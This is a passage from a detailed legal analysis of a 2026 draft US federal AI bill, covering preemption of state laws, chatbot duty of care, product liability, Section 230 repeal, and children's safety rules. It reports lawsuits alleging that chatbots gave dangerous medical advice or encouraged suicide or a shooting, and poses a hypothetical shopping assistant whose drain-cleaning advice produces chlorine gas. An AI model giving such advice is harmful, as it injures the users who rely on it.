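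The draft would also give states a large role in enforcing federal law. State attorneys general could sue under Titles I, IV, V, VII and XIV, so dozens of officials could interpret the same national rule differently. Under Titles I, IV and XIV, a state could not sue a company under the federal rules while the FTC was suing it for the same violation. In what appears to be a drafting mistake, Title I places the duty of care on chatbot developers but lets states sue a "covered platform", a term it does not define. A developer could therefore argue that states have no power to sue it.

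### Section 1701 and laws written for AI

Section 1701 is headed "Preemption", but it is a savings clause. It overrides the bill's other provisions, so nothing in the bill can preempt "any generally applicable law". Its two examples of such law are common law and "a scheme of sectoral governance", meaning the rules for a particular industry. A patient could still sue for negligence over a misdiagnosis a doctor made with an AI tool, and a state insurance department could still regulate insurers that set prices with algorithms.

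Section 1701's protection of common law is broad enough to conflict with other parts of the draft. Section 1202(g) would bar new common-law claims over digital replicas, but Section 1701 protects common law without a cut-off date. Section 721 would make some liability waivers unenforceable, but those waivers might be enforceable under state contract law, which is mostly common law. A court would probably resolve the conflict over waivers by reading Section 1701 narrowly, because otherwise Section 721 would achieve very little. The conflict over replicas is harder to resolve, and it could weaken the draft's only ceiling on state law.

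Section 1701 does not protect state laws written specifically for AI, such as California's SB 53. A company challenging one of these laws could argue that by preserving generally applicable law, Congress implied that other state laws would be preempted. It could also argue that the savings clause would be pointless if the rest of the bill preempted nothing, and that the bill's full name refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

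This argument is weak, because a state law that falls outside a savings clause is not automatically preempted. The House moratorium of 2025 paired a similar exemption with a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the March draft has no such ban. Section 1701 is probably left over from the December summary, where the same exception limited the clause on frontier developers that Blackburn later cut. The section still limits Title XII and protects general laws from claims of implied conflict.

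For most state AI laws, a court would ask whether the law conflicts with a particular provision of the federal act. Field preemption would be hard to argue because Titles IV, V and VII expressly leave room for state law, and a court would give the bill's name little weight against its operative text. The presumption against preemption would also help states in courts that apply it, especially on child safety and consumer protection.

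State laws on AI in a single industry fall between the two categories. A statute limiting how health insurers use algorithms to deny claims is written for AI, but it is also part of a state's insurance regulation. Section 1701 includes laws within a scheme of sectoral governance "that may address artificial intelligence", so the statute would probably qualify for protection. In most cases, such a law would survive even without that protection, because little in the draft could displace it.

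### Four state laws under the two versions

Four state laws show how much the proposal changed between December and March.

| State law | December summary | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Main duties fall | Survives |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Survives | Would have survived, as would its 2026 replacement |
| California's SB 243 | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unclear, but at risk | Existing claims survive, but Tennessee could add few new ones |

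**California's SB 53.** Section 4 of the December outline from Senator Blackburn's office would have displaced SB 53's main duties. It might also have displaced the law's whistleblower protections, because they help employees report catastrophic risks. It would have left SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster in place.

No clause in the March draft displaces California's SB 53. Title VI uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but requires developers to take part in federal testing. A company can do that and still publish the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The most plausible conflict is over secrecy, because some of the federal testing would be classified, while SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. But SB 53 lets them redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law, which removes most of the problem. The draft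 would also leave New York's RAISE Act in place.

Like the December outline, the March draft would not have displaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Title VIII would require annual audits of high-risk AI systems for bias based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Colorado's act addressed bias based on characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, and a company could test for both kinds. Title VII would not have conflicted with the act in any obvious way, because only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the act and it gave injured people no new right to sue.

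The disclosure and record-keeping duties in the state's 2026 replacement are even easier to combine with the federal rules. Neither version is generally applicable law, so Section 1701 would not protect either one, but neither would need that protection.

Title XVI comes closest to addressing Trump's complaint that Colorado's law would force AI models to give false answers. It would let federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It governs what agencies buy, not what states require of private companies. A vendor might still claim that it could not meet both this standard and Colorado's, but it could meet several of the neutrality requirements by disclosing how it instructs and tests its models. Colorado's law, the only state law that Trump criticised by name in the December order, would therefore have survived the bill, even though Blackburn said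 the bill would codify that order.

**California's SB 243**, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to follow a published procedure when users express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

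The December outline had only one sentence on chatbots, promising requirements "to protect kids", and did not explain how they would affect state law. Section 505(e) of the March draft would protect SB 243 if it is "at least as protective" as Title V. The comparison is mixed:

| Subject | California's SB 243 | Title V of the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minors and companion chatbots | Allowed, with safeguards | Banned under 18 |
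| Age checks | None required | Required for all chatbot accounts |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours for known minors | Every 30 minutes for all users |
| Suicide | Published prevention procedure | Fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages it |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | No |

If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find SB 243 less protective because it lets minors use companion chatbots. The court would then have to decide whether the laws conflict, and they mostly do not. A company that reminds users every 30 minutes also satisfies California's three-hour rule, and a federal ban would not violate SB 243, which gives minors no right to use companion chatbots. SB 243 would therefore probably remain enforceable, including its suicide procedure and right to sue. Its rules for minors would matter less because they would help only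 children who got past the federal age checks.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices as well as their names and likenesses, including from AI imitation. It allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute unauthorised imitations and against those who distribute tools whose main purpose is to make them. Blackburn defended the law during the moratorium fight, but her December outline put it at risk by proposing to "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas.

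The March draft would leave much more of Tennessee's law intact. The first exception in Section 1202(g) covers the state's existing claims against people who publish imitations, and the third covers claims against those who distribute the tools. A platform could still argue that some of these claims conflict with Title XII, which protects platforms that remove replicas promptly after receiving a notice. That would be difficult because the draft expressly provides that nothing in the section preempts existing claims. If new technology later exposed a gap in the law, however, Tennessee could not create a new statutory right to sue over replicas in songs or films, unless the replicas were sexually explicit or related to elections.

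### "One federal rulebook"

The March draft would not override any of the four laws, so Blackburn's description of it is misleading. She repeated that description in April in her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company offering a companion chatbot nationwide would have to follow Titles I and V, SB 243 and any stricter state law. The federal rules would set a common minimum, but the company would still have to track every state's laws.

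Some press coverage accepted the promise of a single rulebook. The government technology outlet MeriTalk reported that the draft "would preempt state laws" and did not mention its floors or savings clause. It also said Trump's December order had preempted state AI legislation, which an executive order cannot do by itself. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) lists "preempting state law" among the bill's broad implications. The bill would preempt future digital replica claims and state laws that conflict with it, but that phrase could lead readers to expect much broader preemption.

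Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative Paths* more accurately calls Blackburn's approach "more limited" than the administration's and notes that the bill's individual titles have their own preemption provisions. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq summarises the White House framework as barring states from regulating AI development, "period". Such a rule would probably override SB 53, which Blackburn's draft would leave in place.

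Loring and Ryan's January claim that federal preemption "eliminates the need to track multiple state regimes" was already wrong for companies covered by Colorado's act, and the March draft made it wrong for frontier developers too.

The draft only partly matches Trump's request for legislation. Its federal minimum for children's online safety respects his exception for child safety laws. But he also wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, and the draft has no test based on how much a state law burdens AI companies. A costly state law would survive as long as companies could comply with both it and the federal rules, and it did not obstruct those rules.

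Senator Blackburn's office mentions preemption only once in the title-by-title summary released with the draft, to explain that the bill does not preempt generally applicable law. The summary describes only Title XVI as codifying an executive order, and that order is the July 2025 one on federal purchases of AI, not the December one on state laws.

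## Liability for AI developers and the repeal of Section 230

The March draft would leave most state law in place, so its liability rules would mostly add to the claims people can already bring against AI companies. Title I would create a duty of care for chatbot developers, which government agencies would enforce. Title VII would let injured people sue over almost any AI system. Title III would repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online services.

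### The duty of care for chatbot developers

Title I of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would require every developer of an AI chatbot to take reasonable care in designing, developing and operating it, to prevent and mitigate harm to users. The duty covers only harm that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and that the chatbot's design, development or operation contributed to. Because these need only contribute to the harm, a developer could breach the duty even if a user's illness or decisions played a larger part.

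The FTC would write rules setting minimum safeguards. Title I sets no deadline for these rules, but the general duty of reasonable care would apply 180 days after enactment, so developers might have to meet it long before they learned what the FTC expected. Because the safeguards are only a minimum, a developer that adopted all of them could still breach the duty.

The duty in the draft covers only chatbots, although both the summary that Senator Blackburn's office released with it and Roll Call described a duty on "AI developers" in general. The draft defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and produces new content in response. That might include an image generator that works from written prompts, but not software that steers a car. The definition also excludes bots that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as an airline's rebooking assistant. Title I protects only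 a chatbot's users, so it would not cover someone whom a user attacked after talking to the chatbot.

A breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule, for which the agency can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. Injured users could not sue under Title I. State attorneys general could seek court orders and compensation for residents, but only if the company is a "covered platform", a term that Title I does not define. Title IV's definition, written for its own purposes, covers social networks, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services. Even if that definition applied to Title I, it arguably would not cover a stand-alone chatbot.

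### Title VII, step by step

Title VII contains the AI LEAD Act and treats every AI system as a product. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court for damages, court orders and legal costs. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the draft sets no amount for them. The headings of the two main sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue does not mention businesses. A company that lost money because of a faulty AI system might therefore have no claim.

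The title's definition of harm covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, as well as physical injury and property damage. Traditional product liability law usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

A claimant would have to prove one of four things, on the balance of probabilities:

1. **Negligent design.** The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
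2. **Failure to warn.** The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn adults about open and obvious risks.
3. **Breach of express warranty.** The developer made a specific promise about the system, the system did not live up to it, and harm followed.
4. **Defective product.** The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the user misused it in a foreseeable way.

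The fourth ground is strict liability, so the developer must pay even if it took "all possible care". This ground may also be easier to prove than negligence. The draft attaches the requirement of an alternative design to the first ground, negligent design, so a claimant could try to avoid the requirement by relying on the fourth. If courts read the text literally, few claimants would plead negligent design. But a court might apply the requirement to both grounds, because the draft introduces it with the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which belongs to the fourth.

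Two rules of evidence would also help claimants. A court could infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would help people harmed by large AI models, because even developers often cannot trace a model's behaviour to a particular cause. A system that broke an applicable safety regulation would also automatically count as defective for the risk the regulation addressed, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. If the FTC's chatbot safeguards count as safety regulations, users who cannot sue under Title I could use a breach of them to prove a defect under Title VII.

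Deployers are the companies and individuals that use an AI system, including for personal purposes. They would not normally be liable if they used the system as its developer intended. They would take on a developer's liability if they caused harm by intentionally misusing the system, or if they made a "substantial modification", a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. Someone who deliberately misused a chatbot to hurt another person could therefore be liable as if they had built it.

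A deployer could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer was in court and able to pay, a deployer that had done nothing wrong could ask to be dismissed from the case. If both had contributed to the harm, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that joint and several liability would apply. Joint and several liability usually allows a claimant to collect the full amount from either defendant, but the draft applies it only to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which seems to rule that out.

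Section 721 would void contract terms that waive a right, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability under Title VII or state law. It covers developers' contracts with deployers and the terms users accept. Many technology companies' terms require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and Section 721 appears to void both kinds of clause. Companies would contest that reading because the draft does not mention the Federal Arbitration Act, and the Supreme Court enforces arbitration clauses unless Congress has clearly decided otherwise.

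Claimants would have four years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period would not run while a claimant is a minor or cannot make legal decisions because of mental illness or intellectual disability.

**Foreign developers.** Before offering an AI system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint a US resident to accept legal papers on its behalf. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its systems. Registration would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not ensure that a foreign company had assets in the country to pay a judgment, so the deployer might still have to pay.

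### Section 230 and AI output

Title III would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment without replacing its two main protections. The first prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A social network is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post, although a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints. The second protects services that remove material in good faith.

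It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers AI output. The law protects a service only against liability for another party's information, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider. A chatbot developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but weak when it composes an answer that appears nowhere else, because the developer built and trained the system that wrote the answer.

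The Regional Court of Munich faced a similar question in 2026, under different law. Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. The court ordered Google to stop, treating the summaries as Google's own content rather than a list of search results, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. The ruling does not bind American judges, but under the same reasoning, Section 230 would not protect most chatbot answers.

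If US courts agree, repeal would change little for chatbot developers. It would matter far more to companies that host users' posts, including those made with AI. Title III would also delete a related rule that bars US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments against online services if the judgments are inconsistent with Section 230.

### A retailer's chatbot: who could be sued

Suppose a home-improvement chain licenses a language model, adds its product catalogue and its own instructions, and puts the resulting shopping assistant on its website. An adult customer asks how to clear a blocked drain. The assistant tells her to use a bleach-based cleaner and then an acidic one. The mixture releases chlorine gas, and she suffers lung damage.

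| Defendant | Who could sue | Title | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The customer, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general | VII | One of the four grounds applies |
| Retailer | The same | VII | It substantially modified or misused the model, or the developer cannot answer for the harm |
| Chatbot developer | The FTC and perhaps a state attorney general | I | The assistant can discuss more than a narrow subject |

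The customer could argue that the model developer had a reasonable alternative design, a filter for dangerous chemical mixtures, and that the model was defective regardless of how much care the developer took. The developer would probably blame the retailer's instructions. That defence would defeat the strict liability claim only if a substantial modification was the sole cause of her injury.

The retailer's liability depends on how it changed the model. If the licence allowed it to add a catalogue and instructions, those changes would not be a substantial modification, and the retailer could ask the judge to dismiss it from the case. If it had removed the developer's safety filter without permission, it would face liability as a developer. However, Title VII defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, so the customer could argue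 that the assistant is a separate AI system that the retailer designed and owns. If a court agreed, the retailer would be a developer even if it had made no unauthorised changes, and the protections for deployers would help few businesses that build chatbots on someone else's model.

Under Title I, a retailer's AI assistant would probably not count as a chatbot if it could discuss only the retailer's products, but it would if it also answered questions about history or wrote poems. The FTC could then act against the chatbot's developer, though Title I does not specify whether that means the company that trained the model, the retailer that built the assistant, or both.

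The customer could still sue for negligence under state law. A notice on the retailer's website disclaiming all responsibility for the assistant's advice would probably be void under Section 721.

The date of her injury would matter too, because Title VII would take effect 180 days after enactment and the repeal of Section 230 after two years. For about 18 months in between, defendants could still raise Section 230 against Title VII claims. The retailer would have a better argument than the developer, because it could say that another company's model provided the information. The customer would reply that the retailer's own instructions helped shape the answer.

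### Lawsuits over chatbot harm in late 2026

Adults have already sued over advice from chatbots. A Florida pastor alleges that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Both suits are in California state courts.

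The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026 the Superior Court there coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. Most of the plaintiffs allege strict product liability, negligence or wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect it from strict liability because strict liability applies to products. The families argue that features such as emotional intimacy are design choices and therefore product defects.

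A federal judge in Florida accepted a version of the families' argument in *Garcia*, a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot as a product because the alleged harm arose from its design. This early ruling decided whether the case could proceed, and it does not bind the California court. Title VII would settle the question for federal claims by defining every AI system as a product. It would probably not help people injured before it took effect, because courts presume that new liability is not retroactive.

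Other plaintiffs describe ChatGPT as a service. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer alleges that a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit amounted to the unlicensed practice of law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. Because it is a company, the insurer might not be able to sue under Title VII.

Some claims concern crimes by users. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Title VII would allow such a claim because it does not require the injured person to have used the AI system. The claimant would still have to prove that the system, and not just the gunman's decision, was a proximate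 cause of the harm. By contrast, the White House framework recommends that states not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

State governments have also begun to sue AI developers. Florida filed first, in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The complaint from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs relies on the state's existing law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

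These suits show that states can act against chatbot developers without a new federal law. If Congress corrected the "covered platform" clause, Title I would also let an attorney general win by proving that a company had been careless, without having to show that it had misled anyone about safety.

### The dispute over liability and Section 230

The March draft offers no relief to the small developers that Loring and Ryan worried about in January. Section 2 defines "covered entity" using thresholds such as annual revenue of more than $500 million, but Titles I and VII do not use the term. A student who publishes a free AI model could face the same strict liability as Google. Latham & Watkins advise developers and deployers to review their testing, record-keeping, insurance and agreements on who pays for claims, which would cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one.

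Supporters can answer that makers of ordinary products have no small-business exemption either, and that someone with damaged lungs needs compensation whatever the size of the company responsible. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that chatbot companies should be accountable for the harm they cause. Supporters can also point out that what counts as reasonable care can depend on a developer's circumstances. This is a good answer for negligence, but not for strict liability, which applies regardless of how much care a developer took. Congress could limit the burden by exempting people who release models for free, though their users would then have less protection.

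The objection to repealing Section 230 is that platforms would have reason to remove lawful posts whenever someone complained, because a platform earns little from any single post but could spend heavily defending a lawsuit over it. That would be in tension with one of the bill's stated purposes, to "stop censorship". Repeal could also lead some services to moderate less to reduce their legal risk. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and Congress wrote Section 230 partly in response.

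Defenders of repeal reply that it would not make platforms automatically liable. A plaintiff would still need a valid claim, and the First Amendment would still limit claims based on speech. They also argue that a two-year delay would force technology companies and Congress to negotiate a replacement. But if the negotiations failed, the repeal would take effect anyway.

The First Amendment is also a less convenient defence than Section 230, which platforms value mainly because it can end a weak case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reduced that advantage by holding in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services "big and small" will face longer and more expensive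 cases. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts had already been weakening the section for several years.

Plaintiffs have also gotten around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Section 230 protects the company because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content. If such verdicts survive, platforms would be liable for harmful design even if Congress left Section 230 in place. Repeal would mainly add liability for the posts themselves, where the risk to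 lawful speech is greatest.

Another objection is that one faulty chatbot could lead to suits by the FTC, the Justice Department, many states and thousands of users. Unlike Title I, Title VII does not bar new state suits while a federal case is pending. Supporters could point out that OpenAI already faces government suits in nine state courts and that a federal standard would make the outcomes more consistent. But Title VII leaves most state claims in place, which weakens this argument, since a company could win under the federal standard and still lose under a stricter state one.

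## Rules for children's use of platforms and chatbots

Titles IV and V of the March draft are mainly about minors, while its liability titles would protect users of any age. Title IV, which contains KOSA, would regulate online services used by people under 17. Title V, based on the GUARD Act, would regulate AI chatbots.

### Which platforms KOSA covers and what they must prevent

Title IV of Senator Marsha Blackburn's published text covers online platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. An "online platform" is mainly a forum for user-posted content, such as a social network. The title exempts email, ordinary text messaging, schools, libraries, non-profit organisations, business software, and news and sports sites. Streaming services that choose their own programmes can comply by offering a shorter list of parental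 controls.

Under Section 412, a covered platform must take reasonable care when it creates and implements any "design feature", meaning anything that gets minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively. Examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. The platform must try to prevent and mitigate these harms, if they were reasonably foreseeable and the feature contributed to them:

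- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use;
- patterns of compulsive use;
- physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to disrupt a minor's life;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol;
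- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

Use is compulsive if it is persistent and repetitive and significantly affects an activity such as sleeping, eating or learning. Suppose a video app sends 14-year-olds notifications at two in the morning, and the company's own research shows that many of them then stay up watching. Only the FTC could enforce this duty, and it could argue that the company should have turned those notifications off.

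The duty does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content or from finding advice on preventing the listed harms. The government also may not enforce it based on the viewpoints users express in constitutionally protected speech.

### Controls, reports and personalised feeds

Section 413 would give minors controls over who can contact them, who can see their personal data and location, and how long they spend on the platform. They could also turn off personalised recommendations and see posts in chronological order instead. The platform would have to start minors on the most protective settings it offers. Parents would get their own tools, which are stronger for younger children:

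| | Under 13 | 13 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and account settings | Parents can view and change them | Parents can view them |
| Limits on time and purchases | Parents can set them | Parents can set them |
| Parental tools | On by default | Parents must turn them on |
| Market research on the user | Banned | Allowed with a parent's consent |

These controls apply only to users the platform "knows" are minors, which includes users whose age a reasonable person would have worked out from the circumstances. The duty of care has no such condition, so a platform could breach it without knowing that any particular user was under 17.

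Platforms would have to provide a way to report harm to a minor, and could not help advertise drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to users they know are minors. Social networks and similar forums with more than 10 million monthly US users would also have to publish an annual report based on an independent audit. The report would cover how many minors use the service, the average time they spend on it, how the company uses design features to hold their attention, and how well its safeguards work.

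The rule on personalised feeds protects adults too. Starting one year after enactment, any online platform that ranks content using data its users did not expressly provide for that purpose would have to tell them so and let them switch easily to a feed that does not use such data. The alternative feed could still use search terms, saved preferences, current location and the accounts a person follows, but not browsing history or guesses about the person's interests. Someone who follows gardening channels would still see gardening videos, but the platform could not use the fact that she once lingered on a dieting video to show her more of them. The platform also could not charge users more for switching.

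Some of the bill's text still needs editing. Title IV's definition of "geolocation" relies on wording that Section 431 supposedly adds to a children's privacy law, but Section 431 adds nothing to that law. Another clause preserves the meaning of Section 230, which Title III would repeal.

### KOSA in Congress

Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it did not pass the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson said its duty of care might threaten free speech. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own version as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that the House bill requires "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales.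 The Senate bill requires reasonable care to prevent harms that include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A company with a sensible written policy might satisfy the House bill even if its autoplay feature kept children awake. The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* quotes Blackburn calling the House version "toothless". The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA, with the duty of care, by voice vote on 5 August.

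### The GUARD Act

Title V would apply to anyone who offers an AI chatbot to people in the United States, whatever the size of the business. Section 502 would create two federal crimes, each carrying a fine of up to $100,000 per offence but no prison term. The first is to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of encouraging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or to make sexual images. The second is to do the same with a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age.

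The first offence is broad because the prosecutor would not have to show that any minor had been harmed. Almost any general-purpose chatbot carries some risk of producing sexual material if a user tries hard enough, and a careful developer will know this from its own tests. A court might read "risk" as "substantial risk", but the draft does not include that limit. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes a narrower target, companies whose chatbots "engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors" or solicit them to harm themselves or others.

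**Age checks.** Chatbot providers would have to require every user to have an account. On the day the rules took effect, they would have to freeze all existing accounts until the owners proved their age. They would also have to check new users' ages at sign-up and review verified accounts periodically. A provider could ask for government identification or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably identifies adults, but asking only for a date of birth would not be enough.

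Providers would have to collect as little age data as possible, encrypt it when sending it and delete it once they no longer needed it. They could hire outside companies to run the checks, but they could not share age-verification data with "any other entity". The two rules are compatible only if users send their documents directly to the outside company.

**Disclosures.** A chatbot would have to remind users every 30 minutes that it is an AI system, and it could not claim to be human or a licensed professional such as a therapist or lawyer. It would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

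If an age check showed that a user was under 18, the provider would have to block that user from its AI companions. Breaking the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures or companions could bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The US Attorney General could seek those penalties, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to stop.

### A homework assistant and a role-play app

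The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that provides "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated "interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". Nearly every modern chatbot meets the first condition, so whether a chatbot counts as an AI companion depends mainly on the second.

A homework assistant that can discuss only algebra is probably too narrow to count as a chatbot, so Title V would not apply to it. An assistant that helps with every school subject is a chatbot, so its users would need accounts and age checks. Minors could still use it if it only explained and corrected their work. It is less clear whether they could use an assistant that has a name and a cheerful personality, remembers that a pupil was nervous about an exam, and asks how it went. Those features arguably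 simulate interpersonal interaction, even though the assistant's purpose is to teach. A cautious company might remove them or block minors entirely.

A role-play app that offers users a virtual girlfriend is plainly a companion. The draft's definition, read literally, also covers an app in which a 16-year-old questions suspects in a murder mystery, because talking to invented characters is simulated interpersonal interaction. The draft has no exception for games or fiction, and a parent could not give the teenager permission to use the app.

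These examples partly support the bill's critics. Civil liberties groups fear that the bill's language could stop children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*. Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, replies that it does not ban children from chatbots. He is right about a plain homework assistant, but it is much less clear whether the definition excludes a friendly one. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the ban to products whose main purpose is companionship.

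### The evidence on minors and chatbots

The GUARD Act's sponsors have relied heavily on individual cases. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves joined Senator Hawley when he introduced the bill in October 2025 (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, said it was "alarming to see AI chatbots contributing to incidents of self-harm" (Senator Warner's office, *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Such cases can show that a particular product failed badly, but not how often this happens.

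Hawley has also said that more than 70 percent of American children use these products. The figure resembles one in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. In that survey, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, and the survey did not cover younger children. A third of respondents had used one for social interaction or relationships, which included practising conversation and role-play as well as emotional support.

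In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about chatbots in general. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. If companies responded to a vague definition by blocking minors from general-purpose chatbots, many more teenagers would lose homework help than emotional support.

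Neither survey measured whether companions cause harm. Confiding in a chatbot may make teenagers more isolated, or teenagers who are already isolated may turn to chatbots. The surveys do show that companion use is common enough for even a rare harm to affect many people. This is a reasonable argument for safeguards, but it does not show that a complete ban would work better than, for example, parental controls.

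Some senators prefer parental controls. The CHATBOT Act, which the Commerce Committee approved on the same day as KOSA, would require parental consent before a minor creates an account and let parents oversee its use (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that Hawley's bill leaves parents no say, and notes that companions can also act as tutors, coaches or therapists. Supporters of a ban can answer that requiring consent would do little to help in the many families where parents do not know what a companion says to their child.

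### The dispute over age verification

Title V would end anonymous use of chatbots. An adult who wanted to ask about an abortion, a debt or a violent partner would first have to create an account and prove their age, perhaps with a passport or a face scan. The limits on collecting and keeping data would reduce the damage from a breach, but someone who fears being identified might still not ask.

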